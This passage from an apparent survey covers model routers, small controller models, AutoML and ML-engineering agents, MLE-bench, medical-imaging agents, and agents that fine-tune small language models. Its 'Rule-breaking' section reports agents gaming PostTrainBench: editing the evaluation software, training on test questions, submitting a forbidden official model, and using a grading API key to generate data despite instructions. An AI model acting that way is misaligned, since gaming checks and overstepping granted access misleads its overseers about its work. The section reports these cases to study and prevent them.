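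*PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) chooses the model for each step based on the progress made so far. A language model plans the work and chooses the next role, such as analyst or coder, and a separate router picks the model to fill it. After each step, the software scores progress from 0 to 1, using signals such as the share of requirements met and whether the work has stalled. The router predicts how much each candidate model would raise this score and gives the gain more weight when much of the task remains. It subtracts penalties that grow as the task uses up its time and energy, and picks the model with the highest total. The predictors are small decision-tree models that learn during use, from steps where the router picks a model at random and records the change in progress.

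On HumanEval Plus, a set of programming problems, ProgRouter solved 93.0 percent within its energy budget, against 90.9 percent for the best rival router that also kept to the budget. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 3.5 points below another router but used 11 percent less energy. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the large model Qwen 3.5 35B alone solved 93.9 percent, while ProgRouter solved 79.4 percent. The large model used 42 percent more energy than ProgRouter, which put it 7 percent over the budget that Li and colleagues had set, so the case for ProgRouter depends heavily on their choice of budget. Always using the smallest model solved only 8 percent of the problems and used more energy than ProgRouter, because each failure led to more steps.

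### A controller weaker than its tools

Without tools, Qwen3-8B answers 3.2 percent of the HLE questions correctly and GPT-5 answers 23.4 percent. When a trained Qwen3-8B directs GPT-5 and several other models, the system answers 37.1 percent. The controller can therefore be much less capable than the models it calls. Deciding what to ask, which model to ask and when to stop seems to take less ability than answering the question, at least for a trained controller.

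The system still needs general ability, which comes from the models the controller calls. Orchestrator-8B makes about eight calls per task, of which 4.6 go to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, 3.3 to search and code execution, and 0.3 to the specialist mathematics and coding models together. ToolOrchestra is therefore good evidence that one model can control a system while others supply its general ability, but weak evidence that specialists supply that ability. The controller is itself something of a specialist, because it started as a general model and was then trained only to delegate. It directs mostly general models, whereas in HuggingGPT a general model directs specialists.

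Companies now sell controllers of this kind. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, which direct GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company calls these three models more powerful than the controllers. Fugu reads a request and scores each model without writing any text, and the software sends the request to the model Fugu selects. Fugu-Ultra writes a workflow of up to five steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7 percent and Fugu 59.0, while the best of the three models alone scored 69.2. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Fugu-Ultra led the best single model by 0.2 points.

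Dividing up a task can help even when the same model fills every role. *AOrchestra* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, as both controller and worker, scored 80.0 percent at the first attempt on GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions, compared with 66.1 percent for the strongest rival harness running on the same model. Delegation can also use a separate small controller, mainly to reduce cost.

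There are limits to how small the controller can be. In *SciOrch* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to direct 16 commercial models, but a 4-billion-parameter version could not produce valid task breakdowns in early trials. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, did get a 4-billion-parameter controller to work. They first fine-tuned it on records of successful delegation, including some where a call failed and the controller recovered. Without this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning made the model stop using tools and answer directly. SciOrch did not include this step, so its smaller model may have lacked practice with the format more than ability. Size still matters, though. E3-Orch's score on GAIA fell from 20.5 to 15.2 percent when Liu and colleagues replaced its 7-billion-parameter controller with a 3-billion-parameter one.

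### New tools and new kinds of task

When Su and colleagues gave Orchestrator-8B a price list that was not in its training, its scores stayed within half a point of the originals. Price changes alone therefore don't seem to require retraining, at least for a controller trained with varied prices.

In a harder test, Su and colleagues replaced the language models with others that the controller had never called, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Orchestrator-8B's score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 percent on HLE and from 80.2 to 48.8 percent on τ²-Bench, but only slightly on FRAMES, to 73.8 percent. Much of the fall probably comes from losing GPT-5, because the prompted controllers' scores fell too. A fairer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models in the new set, working alone. Orchestrator-8B beat it on all three benchmarks at less than half the cost, so it had learned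 something about delegation that carried over to the new models.

Orchestrator-8B did less well in an outside test by Yuan and colleagues, who ran the published model with their own tools and three open models of 20 to 30 billion parameters. It averaged 66.2 percent across eight benchmarks, while asking one of those three models each question eight times and taking the most common answer gave 66.9 percent. Yuan and colleagues were promoting a rival controller, and choosing between models matters less when they are similarly strong. Even so, Orchestrator-8B's advantage is modest, since it disappeared when the tools changed.

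The evidence on new kinds of task is weaker. Su and colleagues used synthetic training domains that include e-commerce and travel, which are close to the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench, although they describe their training and test tasks as very different. Liu and colleagues tested E3-Orch on seven benchmarks but had also trained it on two of them, a simulated household and a simulated shop. E3-Orch adapted to a third, larger agent without retraining, but it relied on accurate rankings of each agent's ability and cost, which a real operator may not have.

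Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of transfer by training their controller only on mathematics. Given the same tools and models as its rivals, it averaged 82.3 percent on mathematics benchmarks, about 4 points above the best single model with voting. It led the best alternative by about one point on science and general-knowledge questions, and fell slightly behind the best single model on two coding benchmarks. The controller stayed competitive outside mathematics, but most of its gain was in the subject it was trained on.

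General models also did better on unfamiliar work in a broader comparison. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) tested 57 models on realistic conversations that require tools, and the models specially trained for tool use did significantly worse than the general-purpose ones. Even the best model scored below 44 percent on requests that combined several tool calls.

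## From AutoML to agents that write training code

HuggingGPT, TRACE and Orchestrator-8B all call models that others have trained. When no suitable model exists, somebody has to build one, and software was doing part of that job long before language models could write programs. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses the learning algorithm, model design and settings for a given dataset. Language-model agents now attempt the same job with far fewer limits on what they can try, which makes them more capable but their results harder to check.

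### What AutoML searches

The usual statement of the problem comes from *Auto-WEKA* (2012), which named it combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization (CASH). Hyperparameters are settings that somebody fixes before training starts, such as the number of trees in a model made of decision trees. The user supplies a dataset, a list of algorithms and, for each algorithm *A*, a range of allowed settings *λ*. The software splits the data *K* times into a training part *T*ᵢ and a validation part *V*ᵢ, and looks for the pair with the lowest average validation loss:

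best (*A*, *λ*) = argmin (1/*K*) Σᵢ *L*(*A*, *λ*, *T*ᵢ, *V*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *K*

Here *L* is the error on *V*ᵢ of the model that algorithm *A* trains on *T*ᵢ with settings *λ*, and argmin gives the algorithm and settings with the smallest average error. Averaging over several splits makes the result depend less on which examples are in the validation part.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans and sets *K* to 5, so each split trains on 800 loans and validates on 200. Six algorithms, each with three settings that can take five values, give 6 × 125 = 750 pairs of algorithm and settings to compare, and 3,750 models to train. *Auto-WEKA* uses Bayesian optimization, which trains far fewer models because it predicts from the results so far which settings are worth trying next. It treats the choice of algorithm as one more setting, so a single search covers both algorithms and their settings.

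A person still has to write the list of algorithms and the range of each setting. *Auto-WEKA*'s list was the classifiers and feature selectors in WEKA, an open-source software package. The search can't find an approach that isn't on the list. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main limit of traditional AutoML, which works well inside a well-specified search space but can't readily introduce a new algorithm or change the whole training system.

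### What a language model changes

An agent starts from a written description of the task. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), it has tools for inspecting data, editing code, running experiments and reading validation scores. It writes the whole program, from loading the files to saving the predictions, then runs it, reads the score and revises. In the formula, the set of all programs that run replaces the list of algorithms. No one could list all of these programs, but the search doesn't require it because the language model proposes the candidates.

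*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to identify birds in sound recordings. Its first program computed features of the sound and fed them to decision trees. The next replaced those features with the output of a neural network that other researchers had trained on audio. The agent then fine-tuned a different audio network, adjusted its training schedule and averaged several saved versions. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. An AutoML tool could have adjusted the schedule, but it could have switched to an audio network only if a person had included one among the models it could try.

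An AutoML tool computes the validation loss the same way for every candidate, but an agent often writes its own validation code, so a bug can raise the score without improving the model. For example, a program might accidentally put copies of the same recording in both the training and validation sets, and the model would then score better by remembering the recording.

### A tree search over programs

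AIDE, the agent behind the best results of 2024, searches over programs in a way that many later systems have adapted. According to del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, it builds a tree in which each node is one complete version of the solution, and it works outward from the best version so far. Suppose the task is to detect the calls of right whales in short sound clips, a real competition for which *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 22,692 training clips. With invented scores, a search could go like this:

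1. The language model reads the task description and drafts three complete programs. Program A fits decision trees to simple measurements of the sound, B turns each clip into a picture of its frequencies and trains an image network, and C fine-tunes a large audio model.
2. The harness runs all three. A scores 0.90 on its validation clips, B scores 0.95, and C crashes because it runs out of memory.
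3. The language model receives C's code with the error message and writes a version that processes fewer clips at a time. This debugged version scores 0.94.
4. The harness selects the program with the best validation score, which is B.
5. The language model receives B's code and score and proposes an improvement, such as shifting clips slightly in time to create extra training examples. The new program scores 0.96 and joins the tree as a child of B.
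6. The harness selects again. If the next change lowers the score to 0.955, the search goes back to the program that scored 0.96 and tries something else.

When time runs out, the harness submits the predictions of the program with the highest validation score.

Always choosing the leading program can waste a good idea. C was only just behind B after one repair and might have overtaken it with a little tuning, but this search never returns to C while B's descendants lead. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses at random, with better odds for better programs. At the middle setting of its formula, four programs ranked from best to worst have a 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent chance of being chosen.

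The exact rule for choosing which program to work on next seems to matter little when the language model is strong. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared four rules: refine the latest program, refine the best one, balance high scores against neglected branches, and start afresh every time. They scored each rule by the share of human competitors that the agent beat. The largest difference between rules was 2.7 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant.

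### MLE-bench and its medals

The standard test of these agents is OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, which draws on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams build models for the same dataset and compete for the best score on hidden data. Kaggle doesn't release the hidden data, so OpenAI's scripts split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. The agent gets the competition's description and the data, and submits a file of predictions. By default it has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU).

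A grading script then compares the agent's score with the original human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on the number of teams. In a competition with 2,000 teams, a score in the top 200 earns bronze, the top 100 silver and the top 14 gold. With 90 teams, a score in the top 36 earns at least bronze. The main metric is the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal.

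A person could solve 22 of the competitions, known as the Lite set, in under two hours. Another 38 are of medium difficulty, and 15 would take more than ten hours. Some datasets are very small, such as the bird competition's, which has 258 recordings for training and 64 for testing.

An agent that earns a medal might not have beaten those teams at the time. The test data differ from the originals, and an agent can use pretrained models that didn't exist in 2013, when the bird competition ran. A tiny difference in score can also decide which medal, if any, an agent wins. *MLE-World* (2026) describes an experiment in which plain AIDE won gold in 11.8 percent of runs and a rival search method in 5.9 percent. But the rival submitted valid predictions far more often and ranked about 10 percentile points higher on average. Seventeen of the 31 golds in the experiment came from a single competition.

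### Results in 2024 and late 2026

When OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, the best system, AIDE running on the language model o1-preview, won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview reached 34.1 percent, while GPT-4o rose only from 8.7 to 11.8 percent with 100 hours instead of 24, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*.

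In late 2026, the best systems win medals in more than 70 percent of the competitions. The table shows results on all 75, from OpenAI's leaderboard and Chen and colleagues' comparison. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes one of the systems.

| System | Language model | Computing | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 hours | 17.1 |
| R&D-Agent (2025) | GPT-5 | One V100 GPU, 12 hours | 35.1 |
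| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One H200 GPU, 12 hours | 65.3 |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Up to two GPUs, 24 hours | 70.2 |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | One A100 GPU, 24 hours | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | One A100 GPU, 24 hours | 70.7 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | One A100 GPU, 48 hours | 76.0 |

Pro² Agent has the highest figure, 76.0 percent, excluding a system called Disarray, which OpenAI's leaderboard lists at 77.8 percent but marks as using leaked test labels. Pro² Agent won 57 medals in 48 hours (19 gold, 16 silver and 22 bronze).

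Unlike AIDE, Pro² Agent keeps a list of problems that may be holding back its score, with candidate solutions for each problem and a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each solution. Before it makes the list or writes a full solution, it runs small probes of the data and hardware and searches the web and the research literature. It then tests one change at a time, favoring high-confidence solutions and problems it has rarely tried. If a change improves the score by at least the expected amount, the agent keeps it and raises the confidence value. Otherwise it restores the earlier code and lowers the value. It tunes settings such as the learning rate and combines models only after these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro sets the goals and checks the work, and the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash writes and reviews the code.

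The top few results are too close to rank. Each of the 75 competitions counts for 1.3 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues tested each time budget only once. Going from 24 to 48 hours gained four medals, some of which may be due to luck. OpenAI recommends at least three runs, but three 24-hour runs on all 75 competitions take 5,400 hours of GPU time.

### How much the harness matters

In 2024 the harness made a large difference. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.6 percent of competitions, the general coding harness OpenHands in 4.9 percent, and the older research harness MLAB in 1.6 percent. Language models and harnesses have since improved together, so the table above can't show which of them caused the gains.

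Brilliantov and colleagues compared agent harnesses while keeping the language model, hardware and time the same. In their agent, Malena, the language model edits files and runs code in one long session, with a few extra tools for submitting predictions, checking the time and running jobs in the background. On 30 competitions with the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for the best of four published harnesses. The largest improvement in the study came from letting the model run code and inspect files itself, instead of having it write a script from a prepared overview of the data. Encouraging it to delegate to other agents did not help.

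In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, an elaborate harness did better. On the 22 Lite competitions, Pro² Agent's first complete program earned a medal 57.6 percent of the time, against 12.1 percent for a plain coding loop that used the same language models. But this compares the agents at the start of the search, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues compared results after 24 hours and did not test Pro² Agent. They also found that with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate harness did slightly better than Malena on average. An elaborate harness probably helps most when the model is weaker or the time is short.

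### Training a model to do the engineering

A developer can also train the language model itself for this work, as Su and colleagues did when they trained a controller to delegate. Du and colleagues, who published MLExpert in October 2026, started with a general model that has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. To get enough practice tasks, they built a set of agents that turns old Kaggle competitions into exercises with hidden test labels and a scoring program. The agents produced 160 exercises, and people rejected six because of faulty labels or scoring. Another 134 exercises came from an existing collection. Du and colleagues removed any competition that is also in MLE-bench.

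Du and colleagues first trained MLExpert to imitate examples. It trained on general coding and tool use, then on records of a stronger model, GLM-5.2, working on the exercises. They discarded records in which GLM-5.2 never reached a decent score. When a run got worse after its best submission, they usually cut the later part so that MLExpert would not learn to make good solutions worse.

Reinforcement learning followed. One run can contain many experiments that each take minutes or hours, so waiting for the whole run to finish before giving any reward is slow. Du and colleagues instead treat all the model's decisions between one experiment's result and the next as a unit and give them the same reward:

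- −1 if the model's code crashed
- −0.6 if it ran but produced nothing that could earn a score
- −0.4 for a valid result below the medal threshold
- 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold

The reward for a valid result also rises by 0.2 if it beats the previous valid one and falls by 0.2 if it is worse. Suppose the model inspects the data, rewrites its program twice and runs an experiment that reaches bronze, up from no medal. Every decision in that stretch gets a reward of 1.2, including the first rewrite, even if it was a mistake. This makes the feedback less precise but much more frequent.

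| Stage of training | Medals on the Lite set (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.9 |
| After general coding examples | 47.0 |
| After machine learning examples | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7 |

Each run had 12 hours and one H200 GPU, and the figures are averages of three runs. GRPO, the algorithm that ToolOrchestra used, started from the same model, which scored 62.1 percent, and ended at 56.1 percent, but its results varied so much between runs that the decline may not be real. With GRPO, which has to wait for complete runs, the training software spent 88 percent of its time waiting for data, compared with 39 percent under the new method.

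The much larger models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also scored 72.7 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3, each in one run. These scores are on the 22 easiest competitions, so they are not comparable with the results on all 75. MLExpert also kept most of its advantage in Claude Code, a harness it was not trained in, where it scored 69.7 percent and its starting model scored 42.4.

The supply of exercises and the computing resources needed to run them both limit this kind of training. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent 1,000 research topics and build a task around a real dataset for each, and 555 of the tasks ran properly. Fine-tuning on GPT-5's attempts at these tasks raised the scores of three small models by 6 to 9 percent on a separate benchmark. A server can generate text for many attempts at once, but each experiment needs its own isolated machine, so Yang, Sarwar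 and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict most of the results. They ran only about 10 percent of the groups of attempts for real and used those to correct the predictions. Training went three to four times faster, and the results matched or exceeded those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Building models for medical images

Medical imaging is a good test of whether these agents can build specialist models in a demanding field, since X-rays, three-dimensional scans and tissue slides each need different preparation. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMID, a system that takes a dataset and a task definition and returns a trained model with its code, scores and predictions.

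AMID first examines the files and records facts such as the spacing between scan slices, how rare the target object is and whether several images come from one patient. It uses these facts to choose several methods that already have working code or a pretrained model. Worker agents try the methods in parallel, and AMID then focuses on the most promising ones. Throughout, a separate reviewer process examines a frozen copy of each worker's code. It checks how the data is split, how the score is calculated and whether any predictions are missing. Results that fail these checks can't influence which method wins.

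Liu and colleagues tested AMID on 20 medical-imaging challenges, using GPT-5.5 as the language model and allowing 24 hours on one GPU per challenge. It produced a valid result every time, and it beat the best of three earlier agents on 19 challenges and tied with it on the other. It matched or exceeded the human reference score on four challenges. Those scores come from the original test sets, which are not public, so the comparison is rough.

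Part of AMID's lead over the earlier agents came from a better language model. In outlining tissue types on slides, AMID scored 0.56, while the earlier agents had scored zero or failed outright. When Liu and colleagues reran the earlier agents on GPT-5.5, the best scored 0.52. The gap remained on a dental task, finding and numbering diseased teeth in X-rays, where AMID scored 0.49 and the best of the others scored 0.08. AMID had combined a standard object detector with rules about the order of teeth in the jaw, because a detector alone confuses teeth that look alike.

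AMID did badly on other tasks. It scored 0.19 on improving the quality of ultrasound images, compared with 0.91 for people. The methods that probably suited the task needed long and unstable training, so they looked poor in early tests and AMID dropped them. On a task about the layout of arteries in the brain, its model gave the same answer for every patient.

The winning models often reused specialist models that other people had trained. For tissue outlining, AMID added a small classifier on top of an existing network trained on tissue slides and left that network's weights unchanged. An agent that builds narrow models may therefore depend on existing ones. These results don't show how a model would perform in a hospital, where the scanners and patients would differ.

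### Why the best of many looks too good

All of these systems try many programs and keep the one with the best validation score, which favors programs that scored well partly by luck.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent. On 3,600 validation examples, their scores would vary randomly around 90 with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about 91.25, which overstates that program's accuracy by 1.25 points. The excess would be about 0.8 points with 10 programs and 1.6 with 1,000. The size of the noise matters much more than the number of programs. With only 64 examples, as in the bird competition's test set, the standard deviation would be 3.75 points.

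Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner will look about 1.8 points better than the average program, and half of that lead will be real. Scoring the programs on the same validation set reduces the overestimate, because they share some of their luck. A tree search can make the problem worse by building the next round of programs on a lucky winner.

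The simplest correction is to score the winner once on data the search did not use. In the example, its expected score on the new data is 90. If people then use such scores to choose between several winners, the same bias returns and they need fresh data again.

Repeating runs before choosing a program reduces the noise in the scores. The average of four independent runs has half the noise of one, so choosing among 100 programs by that average would cut the excess from 1.25 to about 0.6 points but require 300 extra runs. Keeping the best ten, running each four more times and ignoring the original scores takes only 40 extra runs and leaves an excess of about 0.4 points. The repeats should use different splits of the data as well as different random starting points, since otherwise they all share the error that comes from using one validation set.

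Hambardzumyan and colleagues built this separation into their agent, AIRA2. Its agents get 80 percent of the labeled data for training. Software outside their control uses another 10 percent to score programs during the search and the last 10 percent to choose the final one. The agents see the search scores but never the labels behind them. Earlier studies had found that long searches eventually made results worse, and had blamed overfitting, in which a program fits the quirks of its validation data. With consistent scoring, AIRA2 kept improving, beating 81.5 percent of human competitors after 24 hours and 83.1 percent after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation had caused most of the earlier decline.

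Brilliantov and colleagues measured how far the submission selected by the agent's validation scores fell short of the one that did best on the hidden test. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when the agent started afresh each time and 1.9 for Malena's single session, probably because Malena reused the same validation code throughout. Part of any such gap is unavoidable, because the best test score is partly due to luck. Running three sessions in parallel produced better programs, but a larger gap canceled most of the benefit.

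Selection also affects published benchmark results. *ScienceFlow* reports an average medal rate of 70.2 percent over three runs. The rate rises to 72.0 percent if a competition counts as a success when any of the three runs won a medal.

### Public solutions and leaked answers

Many successful Kaggle competitors have published their solutions. A language model may have seen them in training, so an agent could earn a medal partly from memory. OpenAI tried to guard against this with a program that compares an agent's code with top Kaggle solutions. The program can catch copying, but not a model that remembers which method won and writes its own code for it. Leaving MLE-bench competitions out of MLExpert's exercises doesn't fully solve the problem, because MLExpert's starting model and teacher could have learned about those competitions earlier. Agents that search the web, such as Pro² Agent,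 could also find a winner's write-up while they work.

OpenAI lists four competitions in which the supplied files reveal the test labels or make a near-perfect score easy. In one, competitors predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and a column in the data names the person who gave the pizza. The four competitions are worth 5.3 percentage points, more than the gap between many systems in the table. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark so that existing results stay comparable. Its leaderboard marks the use of leaked labels only when an agent's developers disclose it.

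Newer tasks are a better check, and Brilliantov and colleagues also tested Malena on 40 problems from NatureBench, which asks agents to beat results published in scientific papers. Malena beat the published results on 21.7 percent of the problems with GLM 5.2 and 26.7 percent with Kimi K3, even though the researchers counted its best attempt on the hidden test. Beating a published result is harder than winning a bronze medal, so contamination can't explain the whole drop. But the medal rates in the table are a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed on a problem that nobody has solved.

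Relying on remembered solutions is less of a drawback for the long tail of narrow models. A company that wants to predict late deliveries doesn't need a new method, so an agent can reuse a well-known one from Kaggle. Kaggle competitions are also easier than this work because each comes with prepared data, a written task and an agreed score, all of which the company would have to supply before the agent could start.

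## Agents that fine-tune small language models

In most Kaggle competitions, the agent receives a labeled dataset and fits a model to it. *TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of MLE-bench's 75 competitions involve fine-tuning a language model. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and a skill it should learn, often with no training data.

The pretrained model is usually a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token but has not learned to follow instructions. Developers call the next stage of training post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) groups post-training methods into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; training on people's preferences between answers; and reinforcement learning on answers that software can verify. The agent has to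 pick a method that fits the skill and the available computing power.

Preparing the training data is harder. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining could draw on decades of public text, whereas post-training needs tasks for the model to practice, and no comparable public stock of tasks exists. An agent therefore has to find examples, repair them or generate them with another model. A training set may contain 200,000 examples, too many for the agent to read, so it inspects a sample and writes code to process the rest. Each training run can take hours, which leaves time for only a few attempts.

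### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests how well agents fine-tune small language models. Each run pairs one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with one of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations in total. The agent has ten hours, one H100 GPU and unrestricted internet access. It gets no starter code, training data or settings, and nobody answers its questions. It then submits a trained model for scoring.

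The agent may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the scoring script or fine-tune any model except the one supplied. Without the last rule, an agent could download the instruction-tuned versions that the developers of all four models have published. Another language model reviews the code from each run, and any run it flags for using test data or a forbidden model gets the untrained model's score.

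The agent is not allowed to train on the test data, but it may look at the questions and run the scoring script as often as time allows. Some of the selection bias that affects MLE-bench can therefore occur here too.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent searched the web for coding examples and wrote a training script, which included a filter that dropped any example containing the name of any of more than 70 test functions. Its first training job, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours at 38 percent complete. That job took more than half of the run's time, and the agent could have estimated its length in minutes. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7 percent of 150 problems.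 A last job on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 percent. The run cost $4.62 in language-model fees.

### What the scores mean

The table gives the average score, in percent, across the four base models. The agent is Claude Opus 4.6, which did best in the March 2026 results.

| Benchmark | Skill | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
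| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
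| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The weighted average gives each benchmark a weight of 1 divided by the gap between its official and untrained scores, so the benchmarks that official post-training improves least count most. Competition mathematics, for example, has about three times the weight of function calling.

Much of the rise from 7.5 percent comes from better answer formatting. A base model may know an answer but give it in a form that the scoring software rejects, which is how the untrained models scored 8.5 percent on GPQA when random guessing would score 25. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt fixes part of this without any training and raises the average to 18.1 percent. The best agent's lead over that average comes entirely from the function-calling benchmark. Without it, the weighted average would be 18.9 percent for the agent's models and 19.4 percent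 for the untrained models with examples.

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent beat the official version:

- Gemma-3-4B on function calling, 89 percent against 67
- SmolLM3-3B on function calling, 91 against 84
- Gemma-3-4B on GPQA, 33 against 31

The GPQA result is too close to mean much, because random variation on a test of 448 questions is about two points. The function-calling results are substantial. In this test, the model reads a request and a description of a function, then writes a call with exactly the right values. It helped the agents that a call is either right or wrong, that the format is easy to teach, and that they found public datasets of example calls. Google's developers also had to make Gemma reasonably good at conversation, reasoning, many languages and safety, whereas the agent could spend all ten hours on one skill and ignore any damage to the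 others. This difference in focus can't be the whole explanation for SmolLM3, because its developers had trained it for tool use.

Agents can do poorly even on tasks with a clear score. In competition mathematics, which has exact answers, they reached 5 percent against 29. Learning to reason through a long problem probably takes more training than these agents attempted. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude-based ones added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 percent of its tasks. Several agents also stopped after two or three hours.

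Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1 percent. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 percent for the best agent, little more than half the official models' 51.1 percent. Neither version covers the strongest models of late 2026. An attempt costs only about $50 for GPU time and Opus 4.6 combined.

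### Rule-breaking

In early trials, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex harness edited the evaluation software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base one. Rank and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added a judge that reads each run's code, but the violations continued.

Some of these cases may have been mistakes. The function-calling benchmark's Hugging Face page has the test questions in a section labeled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them with three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89 percent result. Flagged runs are given the untrained model's score, so that result should come from a run the judge passed, although the judge can miss things.

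Other cases are hard to excuse. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code about overfitting to the test. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data, changing only the function names by adding a suffix. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the official version and explained the substitution in a comment.

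An audit of the agents added later found 23 cases of training on test data across five agents, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results give this limited support, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no violations. The particular model seems to matter at least as much as general ability.

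In the clearest breach of an explicit instruction, an agent used an OpenAI access key to generate training data. Two benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the agents had a key for that model, with instructions to use it only for scoring. Two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. At about seven hours, after several failed training attempts, it did so anyway. The instruction had probably dropped out of its context, the text the model can see at one time. A key that worked only inside the scoring script would have prevented the breach.

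### Searching over training strategies

TREX, which Ma and colleagues published in April 2026, organizes fine-tuning attempts as a tree. Its Researcher agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro or the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, looks up papers and public datasets and plans an experiment with three to five variants. The Executor, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, prepares the data, trains the variants in parallel and returns the scores. The Researcher then studies the answers the new model got wrong and records what it learned for later rounds.

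Each round becomes a node in the tree. To decide which earlier round to build on, TREX computes this value for each node *v* and picks the highest:

UCT(*v*) = *Q* / *N* + *c* √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

Here *Q* is node *v*'s total score, *N* is its number of visits, *N*ₚ is its parent's number of visits, and *c* is a constant. The first term is the node's average score, and the second is larger for nodes the search has visited less often.

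Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the search has tried two ways of improving a baseline. Cleaning a public dataset has an average score of 0.60 over six visits, and generating new examples has a score of 0.45 from one visit. With eight visits to the parent, the values are 0.89 for cleaning and 1.17 for generating, so TREX generates more examples despite the lower score. If two more rounds of generating also average 0.45, the values become 0.91 for cleaning and 0.89 for generating, and the search returns to cleaning. AIDE always improves the leading program, so it would have continued with cleaning throughout.

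Ma and colleagues tested TREX on ten fine-tuning tasks, always starting from Qwen3-1.7B, with at most 50,000 training examples per experiment and 20 rounds per task. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the scores of a general model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters and no task-specific fine-tuning.

| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | After TREX | Qwen3-235B |
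|---|---|---|---|
| Writing clinical notes from conversations | 20.5 | 50.2 | 24.0 |
| Editing and generating molecules | 18.2 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| Steps of chemical reactions | 19.8 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Labeling cancer research abstracts | 46.2 | 89.7 | 64.5 |
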